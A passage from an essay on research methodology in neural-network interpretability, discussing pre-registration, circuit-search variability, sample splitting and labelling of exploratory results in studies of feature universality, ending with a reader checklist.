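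Circuit searches leave even more room for choice. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven settings, such as how to corrupt activations and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published implementations. He ran 15,840 combinations on one task in GPT-2 small. About half produced a circuit, and he summarized each circuit by which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. Two combinations gave different summaries 73% of the time. The most common summary placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Someone comparing the circuits of two networks could probably make them agree or disagree by changing the settings.

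Researchers who write down their predictions before testing and report all of them often find that many fail. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied why small language models learn some grammatical rules and then lose them. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. They labelled the other eight unscoreable because a measurement had failed its validity check or an intervention had damaged unrelated abilities. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misleading persuasion, registered two hypotheses, and both failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features and found the reverse. Without a written plan, the researchers could easily have reworded the failed predictions or left them out.

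A test planned in advance can still mislead. Mahale had planned to compare his circuits with random ones. At first the random circuits looked more consistent, with 68% of pairs disagreeing. But any random circuit with more than about 1,000 edges touched every component, so all of these circuits produced the same statement. When he compared circuits of equal size, 27% of the real pairs and 42% of the random pairs disagreed. He reported both comparisons and noted that the corrected result differed from what the pooled figures suggested.

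Researchers also depart from their plans by accident. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a correction for multiple tests but left it out of the code. The paper discloses the omission and reports that the correction changed no verdict. McCann calls a change in how he regularised the weights his one deviation, but he also changed the predictor, the source of the specification and the number of test samples. He discloses each change somewhere in the paper, but a reader needs them in one list.

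The word "pre-registered" can also mean different things. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for dated, digitally fingerprinted files in the project's own repository, and states that no third party holds them. Public registries offer a stronger check on dates, but they can't show what the researchers had already seen. This is a particular problem for universality, since many of the networks, SAEs and match rates are public. A plan should therefore list the results its authors already know. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), for example, disclosed that the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

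### When nobody knows the right measure yet

Many researchers would object, with some reason, that the study of universality is too young for fixed criteria and that early ones would lock in bad measures. Someone who had registered a test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with ordinary CKA would have confirmed a trend that shrank by about half after calibration. When six PhD students tried Hofman and colleagues' form, one registered a way of filling in missing data, decided during the work that another was better, and kept the first because of the plan. No plan could have included unexpected discoveries such as the high-low frequency detectors.

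A researcher who splits her sample can try any measure she likes on some of the networks, fix the best one, and apply it once to the rest. With ten networks, she might explore on four and test on six. The test would then use 15 of the 45 pairs, because 6 pairs go to exploration and she has to drop the 24 that combine an exploration network with a test network. The standard error would be about 30% larger than with all ten networks. Related networks should go on the same side of the split, and the test should also use new text. Li and Sreedhar went further by training networks from three extra seeds and leaving them unevaluated, so that a later test could use them.

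Right after filling in the form, three of the six students in Hofman and colleagues' trial still described responses to a disappointing result that would have involved going back to the test data. Researchers fill in one part of the form before training and the other before testing, and the second part lets them change the plan as long as they record the change. The student with missing data could therefore have switched methods openly.

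A paper can still report exploratory results if it labels them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as pre-registered, as having a rule written before the run, as exploratory or as a pilot. It also allows outcomes other than pass and fail. For instance, it counts a gain of 6.4 points, which missed the registered bar of 8.25, as "unclear".

Labels also help when a registered measure turns out to be bad. Li and Sreedhar had registered a way of counting how often the training text supports each grammatical rule. Their theory's two ranking predictions failed, and they found that the counter had missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count, made afterwards, fitted the rules that the models had lost. They present it as a description, not a confirmed result, because they had not used it to predict the outcome.

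The objection is strongest for a first study of a new kind of feature, where there may be no sensible criteria to register. In that case, researchers should label the whole study exploratory and claim only that the feature is worth testing for in other networks.

### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any paper that claims features or circuits are universal:

1. Which networks does the claim cover, and how many independent ones did the researchers test? Count networks or families, not pairs.
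2. How did they choose the units? If they began with well-known features, they can't estimate the share that recurs.
3. How many units entered the search, and how many did each filter remove?
4. What exactly counts as a match? Look for the threshold, the pairing rule and the treatment of opposite signs.
5. Did the null go through every selection step, including any search for the best layer?
6. How well do untrained networks match, and could the words or pixels alone explain the matches?
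7. Did the researchers measure a seed ceiling with the same SAE settings, text and matching rule?
8. Do the matched units also have the same effects? *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output beside how many have a high cosine.
9. If the claim is causal, what does it assume? Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They ask authors to list these and explain how the conclusion would change if one were false.
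10. Did the researchers try the criterion on a case that should fail and one that should pass?
11. When did they set the criterion, who can verify the date, and what had they already seen?
12. How many predictions failed, and does the paper list every change to the plan?
13. Does the abstract make the same claim as the test? A result about one pair of models, or about the latents that survived filtering, often turns into a statement about neural networks.
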